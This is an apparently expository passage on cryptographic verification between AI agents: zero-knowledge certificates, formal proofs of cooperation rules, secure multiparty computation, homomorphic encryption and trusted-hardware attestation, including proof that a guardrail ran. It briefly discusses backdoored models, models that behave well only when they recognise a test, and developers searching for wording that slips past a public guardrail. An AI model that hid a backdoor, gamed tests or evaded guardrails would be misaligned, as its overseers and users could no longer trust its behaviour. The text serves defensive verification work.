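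These results limit what a verifier can discover by testing or inspecting a model that someone else designed. They don't prevent an honest principal from proving that its agent has no backdoor, especially if it designs the agent to make the proof easy.

### Certificates for every input in a region

It is possible to prove something about infinitely many inputs by checking only a few points. Suppose a tiny network reads one number x and calculates z = 2x − 1. It then applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and cooperates if 4 − ReLU(z) is positive. This argument shows that it cooperates for every x from 0 to 2:

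1. In that range, z lies between −1 and 3.
2. ReLU(z) is 0 at one end and 3 at the other. The straight line through those two points is ¾(z + 1), and because ReLU only ever bends upwards, it stays on or below the line in between.
3. Putting 2x − 1 in place of z turns the line into 1.5x, which is at most 3.
4. The score is therefore at least 4 − 3 = 1, and the network cooperates.

The CROWN algorithm does this for large networks, layer by layer. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) combines it with zero-knowledge proofs in a system called PANDA. The prover runs CROWN normally, then proves that the resulting bounds are correct for the committed weights. For the smooth S-shaped functions that some networks use instead of ReLU, checking four points per bound is enough.

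*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) certifies to a loan applicant that the model's decision doesn't depend on a sensitive feature such as gender, either for the applicant or for anyone whose other details are similar enough. A ReLU network divides the possible inputs into flat-sided regions, and the algorithm searches outwards from the applicant until it reaches a side where the decision changes. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The tested networks had two hidden layers with at most eight neurons each, and on one data set each proof took an average of 1.17 minutes.

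PANDA handles 2.9 million parameters. On one processor core, a proof takes just under four minutes with ReLU and about five and a half with the smooth functions, and verification takes 10 to 14 seconds. Running CROWN without a proof takes less than half a second. The prototype leaves out the masking that would make its proofs zero-knowledge, which Zhong and colleagues expect would increase proving time by only a small constant factor.

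*FairZK* (2025) handled a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds by proving a less specific kind of fairness. It calculates a fairness bound from the weights and summary statistics about the inputs, so it doesn't certify the decision for any particular person.

For agents, the main problem is that each of these certificates covers only inputs close to one chosen input, while the formula covers every message. PANDA is also slow on large networks, because its running time grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of their width. By that rule, a network with 64 layers of 5,120 neurons would take about 32,000 times as long as PANDA's largest ReLU network, or nearly three months for a single region. CROWN also fails to certify some true claims, because its straight lines are only approximations. Exact methods avoid this, but the problem is NP-hard, so every known exact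 method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

The formula is probably false for a large language model, because people keep finding odd prompts that change a model's answer. If it is false, no valid proof of it exists.

### Short rules that a prover can verify completely

A hand-written rule avoids these difficulties:

> If V(m) = 1, cooperate; otherwise defect.

Let v mean "the message contains a valid proof" and c mean "the agent cooperates". A message would break the property only if v were true and c were false. The rule guarantees that v ⇒ c, so no such message exists, and we can conclude this without examining any messages.

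The agent can still use a language model to draft offers or set prices, as long as the rule makes the final choice. If y is whatever the model outputs, the property becomes:

∀m ∀y: V(m) = 1 ⇒ D(m, y) = cooperate

The same proof works because the rule doesn't depend on y. A backdoor in the model might still produce a bad price, but it couldn't change the decision to cooperate.

The property refers to itself, since a valid proof here is a proof of this same property. This causes no trouble because V is a fixed public program and the argument doesn't depend on how V works. Each principal can prepare its proof before the agents meet. When they exchange proofs, A learns that B's rule cooperates with anyone who has a valid proof, which includes A. These rules only have to check a proof, whereas DUPOC has to search for one about its opponent's code.

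Formal verification means proving that a program meets a specification. This often means showing that a logical formula has no solution, as Luick, Kolesar and colleagues (2024) note in *ZKSMT*. Here the formula was "v and not c". *Formal Verification of Zero-Knowledge Circuits* (2023) contrasts such a proof, which is unconditional, with a zero-knowledge proof, which gives overwhelming statistical evidence. A prover can combine the two by writing a formal proof about its program, then showing in zero knowledge that every line follows from earlier ones by an allowed rule.

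Several systems do this in different logics. Luick and colleagues' ZKSMT covers formulas that mix true-or-false logic with richer theories. zkPi, by Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh, proves that a theorem has a valid proof in Lean without revealing the proof, which might disclose details of a secret program. It won a prize from the US National Security Agency, according to SoS-VO's *2025 Best Scientific Cybersecurity Paper Competition Winner*. *Coinductive Proofs of Regular Expression Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2025) describes Crêpe, a more specialised system that can show that two hidden text-matching patterns accept exactly the same texts.

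*Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) points out that ZKSMT and zkPi prove a public statement and hide only the argument for it. When the program is secret, the statement about it contains secrets too. In the paper's own system, the prover commits to the program and publishes the specification, along with a certificate that the program meets it.

For example, the specification might be that an agent never waits forever for a reply. The certificate assigns each state of the program a non-negative whole number that never rises from one state to the next and falls with each step the agent keeps waiting. The number can't keep falling forever, so the waiting must end. The prover then shows in zero knowledge that every step of the hidden program meets these conditions.

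The system has two versions. One goes through every state of the program and is faster for small programs. The other handles much larger programs, but only if their conditions are linear inequalities. For example, the principal of the agent that gives in to threats of £50,000 or more might want to prove that the agent never gives in to a threat of £10,000 or less, while keeping the true threshold secret. If L is the threatened loss, a counterexample would need both L − 50,000 ≥ 0 and 10,000 − L ≥ 0. Adding these gives −40,000 ≥ 0, which is impossible. By Farkas' lemma, any set of linear inequalities with no solution has a weighted sum that is impossible in this way. The prover commits to the numbers and the weights, then proves that the weighted sum gives a contradiction.

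Berrang and colleagues tested the version for linear inequalities on standard communication protocols, using a cloud machine with 32 virtual processors. A simple connection protocol took one minute to prove and ten seconds to check. A model of how a computer requests a network address, with about two million states, took 25 minutes to prove and three to check. The computation required depends more on the number of logical conditions than on the number of states. A scheduler for five processes has only about 1,200 states but produces 38,427 conditions, and the prover ran out of memory on it.

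These examples are far more complicated than a rule with two branches, so the computation needed to prove conditional cooperation should not be an obstacle. However, a verifier who accepts the proof learns exactly when the agent will cooperate, because the two lines of the public specification that define conditional cooperation fix D(m) for every message. The agent's prices, its threat threshold and the rest of its code can stay hidden. Berrang and colleagues leave it to users to choose specifications and certificates that don't reveal too much, and describe how to do this systematically as an open problem.

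### Training histories

B's principal might instead try to prove how it trained the model, for instance that the training data contained no examples of betrayal. It would commit to the data and the starting weights, then prove every step of training. Each step runs the model forwards, works backwards to find how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights.

The time needed to prove training adds up over thousands or millions of steps. Liang and colleagues cite 882 seconds per step for Kaizen, a system tested on an image-recognition network with 10.1 million parameters. At that rate, ten thousand steps would take 102 days. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that VeriLoRA proves a fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-parameter language model in about 250 seconds. VeriLoRA is faster partly because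 this form of fine-tuning trains only a small add-on to the model.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose checking random parts of the training run instead. The trainer would publish hashes of its intermediate results during the run, and devices on the network cables would hash the traffic between machines. Without those devices, a trainer could invent consistent hashes for a run that never happened. An auditor would later pick steps at random, and the trainer would repeat them and prove in zero knowledge that the results matched the hashes. Unlike the older systems, this one would check the floating-point calculation the GPUs performed.

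Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the extra work during training would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, not counting the proofs themselves. Nobody has built the system. They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about three years and list 13 open problems, so these figures are best read as targets.

Even a perfect training history wouldn't prove the formula, because honest training on harmless data can still produce a model that defects on some unusual message. It wouldn't rule out a deliberate backdoor either. In Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction, the attacker used the prescribed algorithm and data and tampered only with the random numbers, so a verifier would want those numbers to come from a source the principal couldn't influence.

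### Whether the data is true

Agents also need to prove facts about data, such as that an order is within a spending limit. These proofs take much less computation than proofs about a model. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent that must show a risk-control agent that a client's order doesn't exceed $10 million. The order is for $7.35 million, but the risk-control agent needs to know only that it is within the limit.

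The trading agent publishes a cryptographic commitment to the amount, using a type of commitment that allows arithmetic on hidden numbers. The verifier can subtract it from the limit to get a commitment to the difference, here $2.65 million, without learning the amount or the difference. The trading agent then proves that both hidden numbers, in cents, lie between 0 and 2³² − 1. An order for $12.5 million would leave a difference of minus $2.5 million. Because the arithmetic is modulo a large prime, that negative number would wrap around to an enormous positive one, and the proof about the difference would fail.

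The 608-byte proof took 6.2 milliseconds to produce and 1.0 millisecond to check on one virtual processor, so agents could attach one to almost every message. Each proof is tied to a particular order and request, so an agent can't reuse it for another order. The people who set policy sign the limit, because an agent controlled by an attacker could otherwise register a looser one. Gopalakrishna tried to tamper with, replay and forge proofs, and the system rejected every attempt.

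The proof does not show that the order is really for $7.35 million. It would still be valid if a dishonest agent committed to that figure while the company's database recorded $12.5 million. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap and considers it a more serious limit on such systems than the resources needed to generate proofs.

One remedy is to have the database sign the cryptographic commitment, so the agent can't substitute its own number. Another uses remote attestation, in which hardware signs a report of which program is running. Gopalakrishna's design ties that report to the proof, so a verifier can check that an approved program produced the committed number. The tests used a stand-in for the hardware, with a signing key that anyone could derive, so they show that the parts work together but not that the system is secure. The program must also receive its data through an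 encrypted connection to the database, or the machine's owner could give it false figures.

Even then, the database may be wrong. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, give the example of a program that fetches a weather report. The system can guarantee which website the report came from, but not that it is raining in New York. Similarly, the country with the strong army could prove in milliseconds that a committed number of troops exceeds some threshold, without revealing its weak point, but its rival would still need a reason to believe that the troops exist.

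## Secure multiparty computation: a joint verdict on two secret agents

A zero-knowledge proof lets the verifier learn whether one agent has a property, regardless of what the verifier's own agent is like. B's principal may be willing to reveal that its agent has some property only to a party whose agent has it too. Other questions concern both agents, such as whether a buyer's highest price is at least as high as a seller's lowest, or whether two hidden programs would cooperate with each other. Neither side can prove the answer to such a question alone, because it depends on secrets from both agents and each side knows only its own.

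If both sides trusted the same referee, they could hand over their files and ask for a one-word verdict. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) replaces the referee with an exchange of messages. Stanford's *Multi-party computation I* defines the basic form of security by comparing the protocol with the referee. A dishonest party must learn nothing from the protocol that it could not have worked out from its own input and the referee's answer.

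### Multiplying two hidden bits

Let x be 1 if A's agent passes an agreed test and 0 if it fails, and let y be the same for B's agent. The product xy is 1 only if both pass, so it can serve as the joint verdict.

The parties calculate modulo 11 and split every number into two random shares that add up to it. To share x = 1, A picks a random number, say 7, keeps it and sends B 5, because 7 + 5 = 12, which is 1 modulo 11. B learns nothing about x from the 5, because B would have been just as likely to receive it if x were 0, in which case A would be holding 6. In the same way, B splits y = 1 into 4 for A and 8 for itself.

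Adding hidden numbers takes no messages, since each party just adds its own shares. Multiplying is harder because the product (7 + 5) × (4 + 8) includes 7 × 8 and 5 × 4, each of which combines a number only A holds with one only B holds. The standard solution is to prepare a triple in advance, made up of two random numbers a and b and their product c. Here a = 3, b = 5 and c = 4, because 15 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 11. Each party knows only its own shares of these values.

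| | Value | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| y | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| a | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| b | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| c | 4 | 8 | 7 |

1. Each party subtracts its share of a from its share of x and announces the result. A gets 7 − 9 = −2, which is 9 modulo 11, and B gets 0. The total is d = x − a = 9.
2. They do the same with y and b. A gets 2 and B gets 5, so e = y − b = 7.
3. Since x = a + d and y = b + e, the product xy equals c + db + ea + de. A works out its share as 8 + 9×2 + 7×9 + 9×7 = 152, which leaves 9. B leaves out the last term, which must be counted only once, and gets 7 + 9×3 + 7×5 = 69, which leaves 3.
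4. They reveal these shares, and 9 + 3 = 12 leaves 1. Both agents pass.

Announcing d = 9 does not reveal x, because d would be 9 either if x = 1 and a = 3 or if x = 0 and a = 2, and the two values of a were equally likely. The parties must use each triple only once. If they used a = 3 again for a second bit and announced 8, they could subtract 8 from 9 and learn that the first bit was 1 and the second 0.

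The triples don't depend on the inputs, so the parties can obtain them before the agents meet. They can generate the triples with another protocol or get them from a dealer. A dealer colluding with B could reveal a and b to B, which could then combine them with d and e to recover both inputs. Lecture notes from Stanford suggest using secure hardware as the dealer.

Additions and multiplications are enough to build any calculation with a fixed number of steps, so the test can run on shares of the two programs, with x and y existing only as shares. But the calculation can't stop early, because the stopping time would reveal something about the code, so a proof-searching program like DUPOC would always have to search to its full limit. It takes less computation for each party to find a proof on its own and enter it with its program, so that the joint calculation only has to check the proof.

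### What one bit reveals

If A's agent passes, the verdict is the same as B's bit, so A learns that bit. If A's agent fails, the verdict is 0 whatever B's bit is, so A learns nothing about B. An honest agent that fails the test therefore can't find out whether the other agent passes.

The parties could also agree on Tennenholtz's copy-matching test, with a verdict of 1 if the two programs are identical and 0 otherwise. Each party would learn only whether the other's program is identical to its own, so a 1 would reveal no code it doesn't already hold, and a 0 would rule out only one program the other might have.

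MPC keeps the calculation private but reveals the answer, and a series of answers can reveal more than any one of them. Suppose B can repeatedly ask whether A's agent gives in to a threat, choosing the size of the threat each time. By halving the range with each question, B can find any whole-pound threshold up to £1 million in 20 questions. A principal should therefore limit the number of questions as well as their content, though a limit on number is hard to enforce if a counterparty can return under a new name.

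### Running a test on encrypted code

A 2017 proposal for zero-knowledge cooperation instead uses fully homomorphic encryption to produce a one-bit verdict. This kind of encryption lets someone calculate with encrypted data without being able to read it.

A toy version works on single bits. A's secret key is an odd number, say 101. To encrypt a bit, A takes a random multiple of 101, adds a small random even number and then adds the bit. A 1 might become 7×101 + 6 + 1 = 714, or 4×101 + 4 + 1 = 409. To decrypt, A divides by 101 and checks whether the remainder is odd. B, who doesn't have the key, can multiply the two encrypted bits to get 292,026. The remainder is 35, which is odd, so A decrypts the product as 1, the correct answer for 1 × 1.

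The small random numbers grow with each multiplication. If B multiplies by 409 again, the product of the remainders is 175. This is more than 101, so dividing by 101 leaves 74, which is even, and A would wrongly read a 0. Real schemes use far larger numbers and a slow procedure called bootstrapping, which refreshes an encrypted value before the error gets too big.

The proposal has five steps:

1. A encrypts its source code with its own key and sends it to B.
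2. B runs a program called a validator on the encrypted code. The validator checks whether the code is trustworthy, outputs 1 or 0, and signs this answer with B's signing key. The result is still encrypted under A's key, so B can't read it.
3. B sends the result to A, who decrypts it.
4. A checks that it contains only a 1 or a 0 and a signature, and returns it to B.
5. B checks the signature. A can't forge it, so the answer must have come from B's validator.

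B should also have the validator sign a fresh random number, so that A can't return an answer B signed earlier for a better-behaved program. A should require a type of signature that allows only one valid signature per message, because B could otherwise hide pieces of A's code in the choice of signature.

The comments on the proposal also revealed a deeper flaw, which is that A can see the result but not which program produced it. B could swap the validator for a program that checks whether A gives in to a threat of £50,001. The output would still be a signed 1 or 0, so A would decrypt it and hand it over. Checking the format stops B from extracting the whole code, but B can still learn any one bit it chooses. The proposer agreed, and could not think of a way for both sides to be sure which program B had run.

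MPC provides one. Cryptographers showed in the 1980s that two parties can jointly compute any function even if one of them cheats, although the cheater can still quit early. The parties agree on the validator beforehand and each carries out half of every step, so B can't change the validator without A's help. B could also keep the homomorphic method and add a zero-knowledge proof that it ran the agreed validator.

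The multiplication above isn't strong enough here, because it is secure only if both parties are what cryptographers call semi-honest, meaning that they follow the instructions. If B's agent fails the test, B can add 1 to its final share and turn the verdict from 0 into 1. The usual defence, covered in Escudero's *An Introduction to Secret-Sharing-Based Secure Multiparty Computation* (2022), is to attach authentication codes to the shares. The parties hold shares of a secret key, say 6, and every hidden number z comes with shares of a tag, 6z. If B adds 1 to z, it must also add 6 to the tag, but it doesn't know the key. B would guess right one time in eleven modulo 11, and almost never with the large primes that real systems use.

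A sealed box could do the same job without the cryptography. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagines a world of emulated human minds that can copy themselves. A president wants to start a war for reasons that must stay secret, and a citizen has doubts. A copy of each goes into a safe, where the president's copy explains everything. Only one bit comes out, indicating whether the citizen's copy was persuaded. These boxes are called "spur safes", where a spur is a short-lived copy.

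The safe is more flexible than a fixed test because the citizen's copy can ask follow-up questions. But the safe has the same flaw as the 2017 proposal, because the copy could use its one bit to answer a different question and the president would never know. Both sides must also trust whoever built the safe. Current versions use special hardware.

### Decoy programs and early exits

MPC gives the right verdict on the programs the parties enter, but it doesn't check that they run those same programs. B could enter a cooperative program and run a different one. B would then get a favourable verdict it doesn't deserve and also find out whether A's agent passes.

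To make this harder, each principal can publish a cryptographic commitment to its program before the test. The agreed function then hashes each program the parties enter and outputs 0 if a hash doesn't match its commitment. B could still commit to one program and run another, so A also needs a proof of inference, or a report from trusted hardware, showing that the program B runs matches B's commitment.

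The hashing adds more computation. SHA-256, a common hash function, needs about 22,600 multiplications of hidden bits for every 64 bytes. A 10-kilobyte rule takes about 3.5 million multiplications, which is manageable, but 400 gigabytes of weights take about 140 trillion. Hash functions designed for secure multiparty computation need far fewer.

Quitting becomes a problem at the last step, when the parties reveal their final shares. If A sends its 9 first, B can add its own 3, learn the verdict and disconnect without sending the 3. A then has only its own 9, which is consistent with either verdict.

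In 1986 Richard Cleve proved that no protocol can fully prevent this for every function. His example was a coin toss between two parties, either of whom may quit. At the start neither can predict the result, and at the end both know it. At some point in between, one party must be able to predict the result better than the other, and that party can quit if it dislikes the likely result. Adding rounds makes this advantage smaller but never removes it. The same applies to XOR, which is 1 if two bits differ, because the XOR of two random bits, one from each party, is a coin toss.

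Cryptographers responded with weaker forms of fairness. In gradual release, the parties lock their final shares with, say, 80-bit keys and take turns revealing one bit of their keys, with evidence that each bit is correct. If B quits while it still lacks 20 bits of A's key, A lacks at most 21 bits of B's, so A has at most about two million keys to try and B has about one million. This works only if the two have similar computing power. In optimistic exchange, a trusted third party gets involved only if somebody quits, and then completes the exchange.

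Gordon, Hazay and colleagues (2008) showed in *Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* that complete fairness is possible for two-party functions with a small set of inputs and no "embedded XOR", meaning no choice of two inputs per party on which the function behaves like XOR. For two decades researchers had assumed it was impossible for any interesting two-party function. The joint verdict xy meets both conditions, because there are only four combinations of input bits and xy is 1 for just one of them, whereas XOR is 1 for two.

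This doesn't combine well with the defence against decoys. In the theorem's setting, a cheating party can enter whichever bit it likes. Once cryptographic commitments fix the inputs, the parties are in effect exchanging two certified facts, and the inputs are whole programs rather than single bits, so the theorem no longer applies.

A can limit the damage by treating an unfinished run as a failed test. If B quits early, it may learn that A's agent passes, but A then defects. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, B then gets at most 1 instead of the 3 it could have had, so B gains by quitting only if it values the information more than the deal.

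### What language models cost under encryption

*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) surveys 62 systems that run language models and similar networks on hidden data. The largest conventional model any of them handled has 13 billion parameters, a record set in 2024. Public models have since passed a trillion parameters. Matrix products make up most of the computation in ordinary use, but they are fairly efficient under MPC. The nonlinear functions between them take many rounds of messages and account for most of the overhead.

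The survey compares the time that four systems need to generate one token, and projects it to larger models:

| System | 7–13 billion parameters | 70 billion (projected) | 405 billion (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA (two parties and a dealer) | 23–38 seconds | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| PUMA (three parties) | 164 seconds | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| BumbleBee (two parties) | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
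| NEXUS (homomorphic encryption, single query) | 28 minutes | 4 hours | 23 hours |

SIGMA's reported times exclude preparation. For each token, the dealer must supply 255 to 419 gigabytes of keys, or about 1.4 terabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model. Sending 1.4 terabytes over a fast local network takes around 20 minutes. If A wanted one-token answers to 300 secret scenarios from a 7-billion-parameter model, SIGMA would need nearly two hours, plus the time to prepare and send about 77 terabytes of keys.

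Such figures depend heavily on what researchers count. *From Models to Services* (2026) puts PUMA at about five minutes per token, while Das and colleagues count only the extra time needed to generate a second token, which excludes the time spent reading the prompt. They found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems in their survey could be compared directly. Most of the systems also assume semi-honest parties. Two agents with reason to distrust each other would need protection against cheating, which adds overhead.

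Homomorphic encryption has become faster. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used their open-source system, Themis, to run an 8-billion-parameter model on an encrypted 128-token prompt in 366 seconds on one H100 GPU, compared with 1,652 seconds for an earlier method on the same hardware. They replaced the model's nonlinear functions with polynomials, which made it slightly worse at predicting text in an unencrypted trial.

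The server in this system sees its own weights but not the prompt. A could therefore encrypt its test scenarios and have B run its own model on them, so that B's principal couldn't read the questions or answer them by hand. Three hundred scenarios would take about 30 hours. But a model trained to behave well in tests would still recognise a test, because it performs the same calculation on encrypted text as on plain text. Fan and colleagues also assume that the server follows instructions, so nothing would stop B from using a different model.

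*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) shows how to catch such a switch. The user inserts three extra tokens at random positions in the hidden prompt, already knowing what the right model outputs for them. The server can't tell which tokens these are, so it has to run the right model on nearly everything. In tests, ordinary rounding differences changed the outputs by at most 10.9 on the researchers' scale, while even one extra training step changed them by at least 471. A variant that adds noise, run with SIGMA, was about 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge proof at the time, several months before FlashProve. The basic version is weak against small changes. With a 100-token prompt, a server that tampers with one token goes undetected about 97% of the time. The method also needs public weights, because someone has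 to compute the expected outputs in advance.

Two faster systems also depend on public weights. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) reports speeds 11 to 14 times those of SIGMA, using two servers that may cheat but must not collude. In the privacy mode of *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026), the client adds a random mask to each input. Because the weights are public, the client can compute the mask's effect in advance and subtract it from the server's answer, while the server does only an ordinary multiplication. Both systems assume that one client knows the whole prompt. A joint test would have to combine A's secret question with B's secret instructions, so neither system fits, even if B's agent is built on a public model and has no other secrets.

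Smaller models are much more practical. *FuseFSS* (2026) runs BERT-large on a 128-token input in about three seconds. BERT-large has about 340 million parameters and can classify or score a text. The two parties exchange 2.4 gigabytes and need 37 gigabytes of prepared keys. A model of that size could score an agent's written policy, though an agent might learn to write policies that score well.

The network in *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026), which scores how well a drug binds to a protein, is smaller still. When the drug, the protein and the weights are all secret, each score takes about 435,000 comparisons of hidden numbers. An older method, which splits the numbers into bits, would need 1,727 rounds of messages and 481 megabytes from each server. Function secret sharing, in which prepared keys let the parties compare masked numbers directly,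 reduces this to 90 rounds and 41.5 megabytes. If each round takes 20 milliseconds, the messages take under two seconds instead of 35. The traffic falls to half a megabyte when only the drug is secret and the network is designed for that case.

Secure computation takes longer when more agents take part. *Federated Inference* (2026) reports that the running time for small neural networks rose from under a second with two parties to several seconds with five, excluding network delays.

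In practice, two agents can therefore reach a joint verdict on a short rule, on whether their price ranges overlap, or on a score from a small model. A hidden test of a whole language model makes sense only for a rare and valuable deal, and is not feasible for the largest models. Trusted hardware avoids most of this overhead. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites benchmarks in which such hardware adds less than 7% to the work of running a model.

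## Remote attestation: hardware that reports which program is running

Trusted hardware adds little computation because the program runs normally and nobody has to prove each step of the calculation. The processor isolates the program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), records what it loaded, and signs a report, called a remote attestation, that anyone can check.

On an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system or the hypervisor (the software that divides one machine into several virtual machines) can read and change every program that runs there. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is designed to keep them out. Allen and colleagues note that most mobile phones already contain one, for instance to protect the face data that unlocks the phone. An attestation is meant to show whether an agent is running the code it cryptographically committed to.

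### One attestation, step by step

Suppose B's agent runs in a TEE and A wants to check it.

1. Before each component starts, such as the operating system or the agent's program, the TEE hashes it and updates a register, a small storage slot in the hardware. The rule is: new value = H(old value ‖ H(component)), where H is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings. Software can update the register in this way but can't set it to a value of its choice. The final value is the measurement.
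2. A sends B a fresh random number, called a nonce.
3. The program in the TEE creates a pair of keys for an encrypted connection. It gives the chip the nonce and the public key.
4. The chip signs these together with the measurement, the firmware version and some settings. Its signing key is meant never to leave the hardware.
5. A checks the signature and then the chain of certificates behind it, which must lead from the chip's key to the manufacturer's root key.
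6. A checks that the nonce is the one it sent and that the measurement is the one it expected. If so, it encrypts its messages with the public key in the report.

Platforms differ in the details, and some hash the whole starting image at once.

A version of step 1 with small numbers shows why the register's value is hard to forge. In this example, the firmware has the number 12, the operating system 30 and the agent's program 45. In place of the hash, a simple rule multiplies the old value by 10, adds the component's number, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. Starting from 0, the register goes to 12, then 53, then 90. If B's principal alters the operating system, changing its number to 31, the register instead goes to 12, then 54, then 3. Under this simple rule, B could hide the change by loading one more component with the number 60, which returns the register to 90. With a real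 hash function, nobody knows how to find such a component.

The certificates stop B from signing a false report with a key it made itself, and the nonce stops it from reusing a genuine report from an earlier time, when it may have been running a different program. A should also refuse a report whose settings show that debugging is on, because debugging lets the machine's owner read the program's memory.

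The report includes the connection key because B could otherwise pass on a report from somebody else's honest machine. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, describe this binding as a standard technique, but it may not be enough. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection, and none prevented an attack in which a client verifies a legitimate server and then encrypts its data to a malicious one. The affected products include Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages privately. The underlying difficulty is that a measurement identifies software, and two machines can run the same software.

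### What the verifier must know beforehand

A needs three things before the first message: the manufacturer's root key, a list of firmware versions still considered safe, and the expected measurement. The manufacturer publishes the first two. The expected measurement depends on the program, and A can trust it only if A knows which source code produces it.

A could read B's published source, compile it, and get a measurement that doesn't match B's report, even if the report is honest. A compiler turns source code into the file that the machine runs, and compiling the same source twice often gives two slightly different files. They may contain different dates or folder names, for example, and a single changed byte gives a completely different hash.

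A reproducible build removes these differences by fixing the compiler version, the dates and everything else that can vary, so anyone who follows the build instructions gets a byte-for-byte identical file. A can then read the source, build it, hash the result and compare that hash with the one in the report. Without a reproducible build, A has to trust whoever says that a measurement matches a particular source.

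Somebody must still read the source code, which is easier if it is short. Xie and colleagues built AEGIS, a relay for the messages that agents send to their language models. Many agents use a relay to reach several model providers through one account, and the relay's operator can normally read and rewrite everything that passes through. In AEGIS, the part that handles the messages runs in a TEE and has only 851 lines of code. The user's software sends nothing until the attestation has passed. To test whether users could rely on AI to audit the code, Xie and colleagues planted ten violations of the relay's rules. One commercially available coding agent found eight and another found all ten. AEGIS added about 6 milliseconds to each request.

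### Processors and GPUs

Intel's first widely used TEE, SGX, isolates a single process. Its newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, so a principal can move an existing agent into one with few changes. Large language models also need a GPU. Nvidia made a protected mode generally available on its H100 in June 2024 and has since extended it to newer chips. When an agent uses both a protected processor and a protected GPU, the verifier receives a report from each, and data travels encrypted between the two chips.

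Confidential computing hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) timed a chain of 96,000 matrix products on Nvidia's B300 with and without it and found a difference of about 0.1%. The delay comes from the link between the virtual machine and the GPU, and its size depends heavily on the software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) used a test program that imitates a language model and sends the GPU about 181 commands per text-generation step. Protection raised the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the processor sent all the commands in one bundle, the time rose only from 2.5 to 2.6 milliseconds.

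Asad and Grunseid ran real models on Nvidia's B200 and found that protection reduced performance by 1 to 3% on well-configured systems and by 30 to 40% on standard software. Training on eight GPUs lost 10 to 13%. Both work for Confidential.ai, but independent measurements on older hardware fall within the same range. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested an H100 rented from Google's cloud for Mozilla's Anonym. Protection delayed the first token by 22% for a model with 7 billion parameters and by 28% for one with 30 billion. Without protection, the same hardware produced 18% more tokens a second with the smaller model and 21% more with the larger one. Even a 40% loss is much smaller than the overhead of FlashProve, which needs about 72 times the GPU time of an ordinary run.

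### Proving that a safety filter ran

An attestation can cover one part of an agent and leave the rest private. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) does this for guardrails, which are filters that check an agent's messages and actions and block those that break a rule. Someone who uses another person's agent online normally has to trust the developer's claim that a guardrail is in place, and the developer doesn't want to publish the agent's instructions.

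Their solution is to put the guardrail in a public program, the wrapper, which runs the private agent inside it:

1. The TEE measures the wrapper and starts it.
2. The wrapper loads the agent as secret data. The agent arrives after the measurement, so it doesn't affect the hash.
3. Every message to the agent, every reply and every use of a tool passes through the wrapper, which applies the guardrail.
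4. For a message x and a reply r, the wrapper computes d = H(x, r) and asks the TEE to sign d along with the measurement.
5. The user recomputes d from the message and the reply, compares the measurement with that of the published wrapper, and checks the signature.

If all three match, the reply passed through the published guardrail, and the user has learned nothing about the agent's instructions.

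Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using GPT-5.1 as its language model. The TEE was Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, so the root key belonged to Amazon. They also ran the agent as a chatbot on Telegram, where a user asked whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched crypto token. The bot advised against it and attached an attestation to its answer.

To check that verification worked, they changed a line of the guardrail in 10 trials, a byte of the attestation in 100 and the reply in another 100. Verification failed every time, as it should. They measured these average delays with two guardrails, Llama Guard 3, which looks for harmful content, and Loki, which checks facts by searching the web:

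| Task | Ordinary server | In the TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 checks a text | 0.42 seconds | 0.55 seconds |
| The agent replies in the same test | 2.05 seconds | 2.83 seconds |
| Loki checks a text | 16.0 seconds | 20.4 seconds |
| The agent replies in the same test | 1.93 seconds | 2.41 seconds |
| The TEE produces an attestation | – | 0.10 seconds |
| The user verifies it | – | 0.005 seconds |

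The TEE therefore made the work 25 to 38% slower. It also needed a larger machine, because a Nitro enclave keeps its whole operating system and software in memory. The rent rose from about 1 cent an hour to 19.2 cents, or 18.5 times as much, which is still less than $5 a day.

Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising this as proof of safety. Guardrails make mistakes, and in their tests Llama Guard caught only 54% of the unsafe texts. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also search in private for wording that gets past it. A financial news agent could then give misleading advice with a valid attestation attached. If a flaw lets the private agent run commands inside the TEE, the agent could also bypass the guardrail without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only agents that consist of written instructions and contain no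 executable code.

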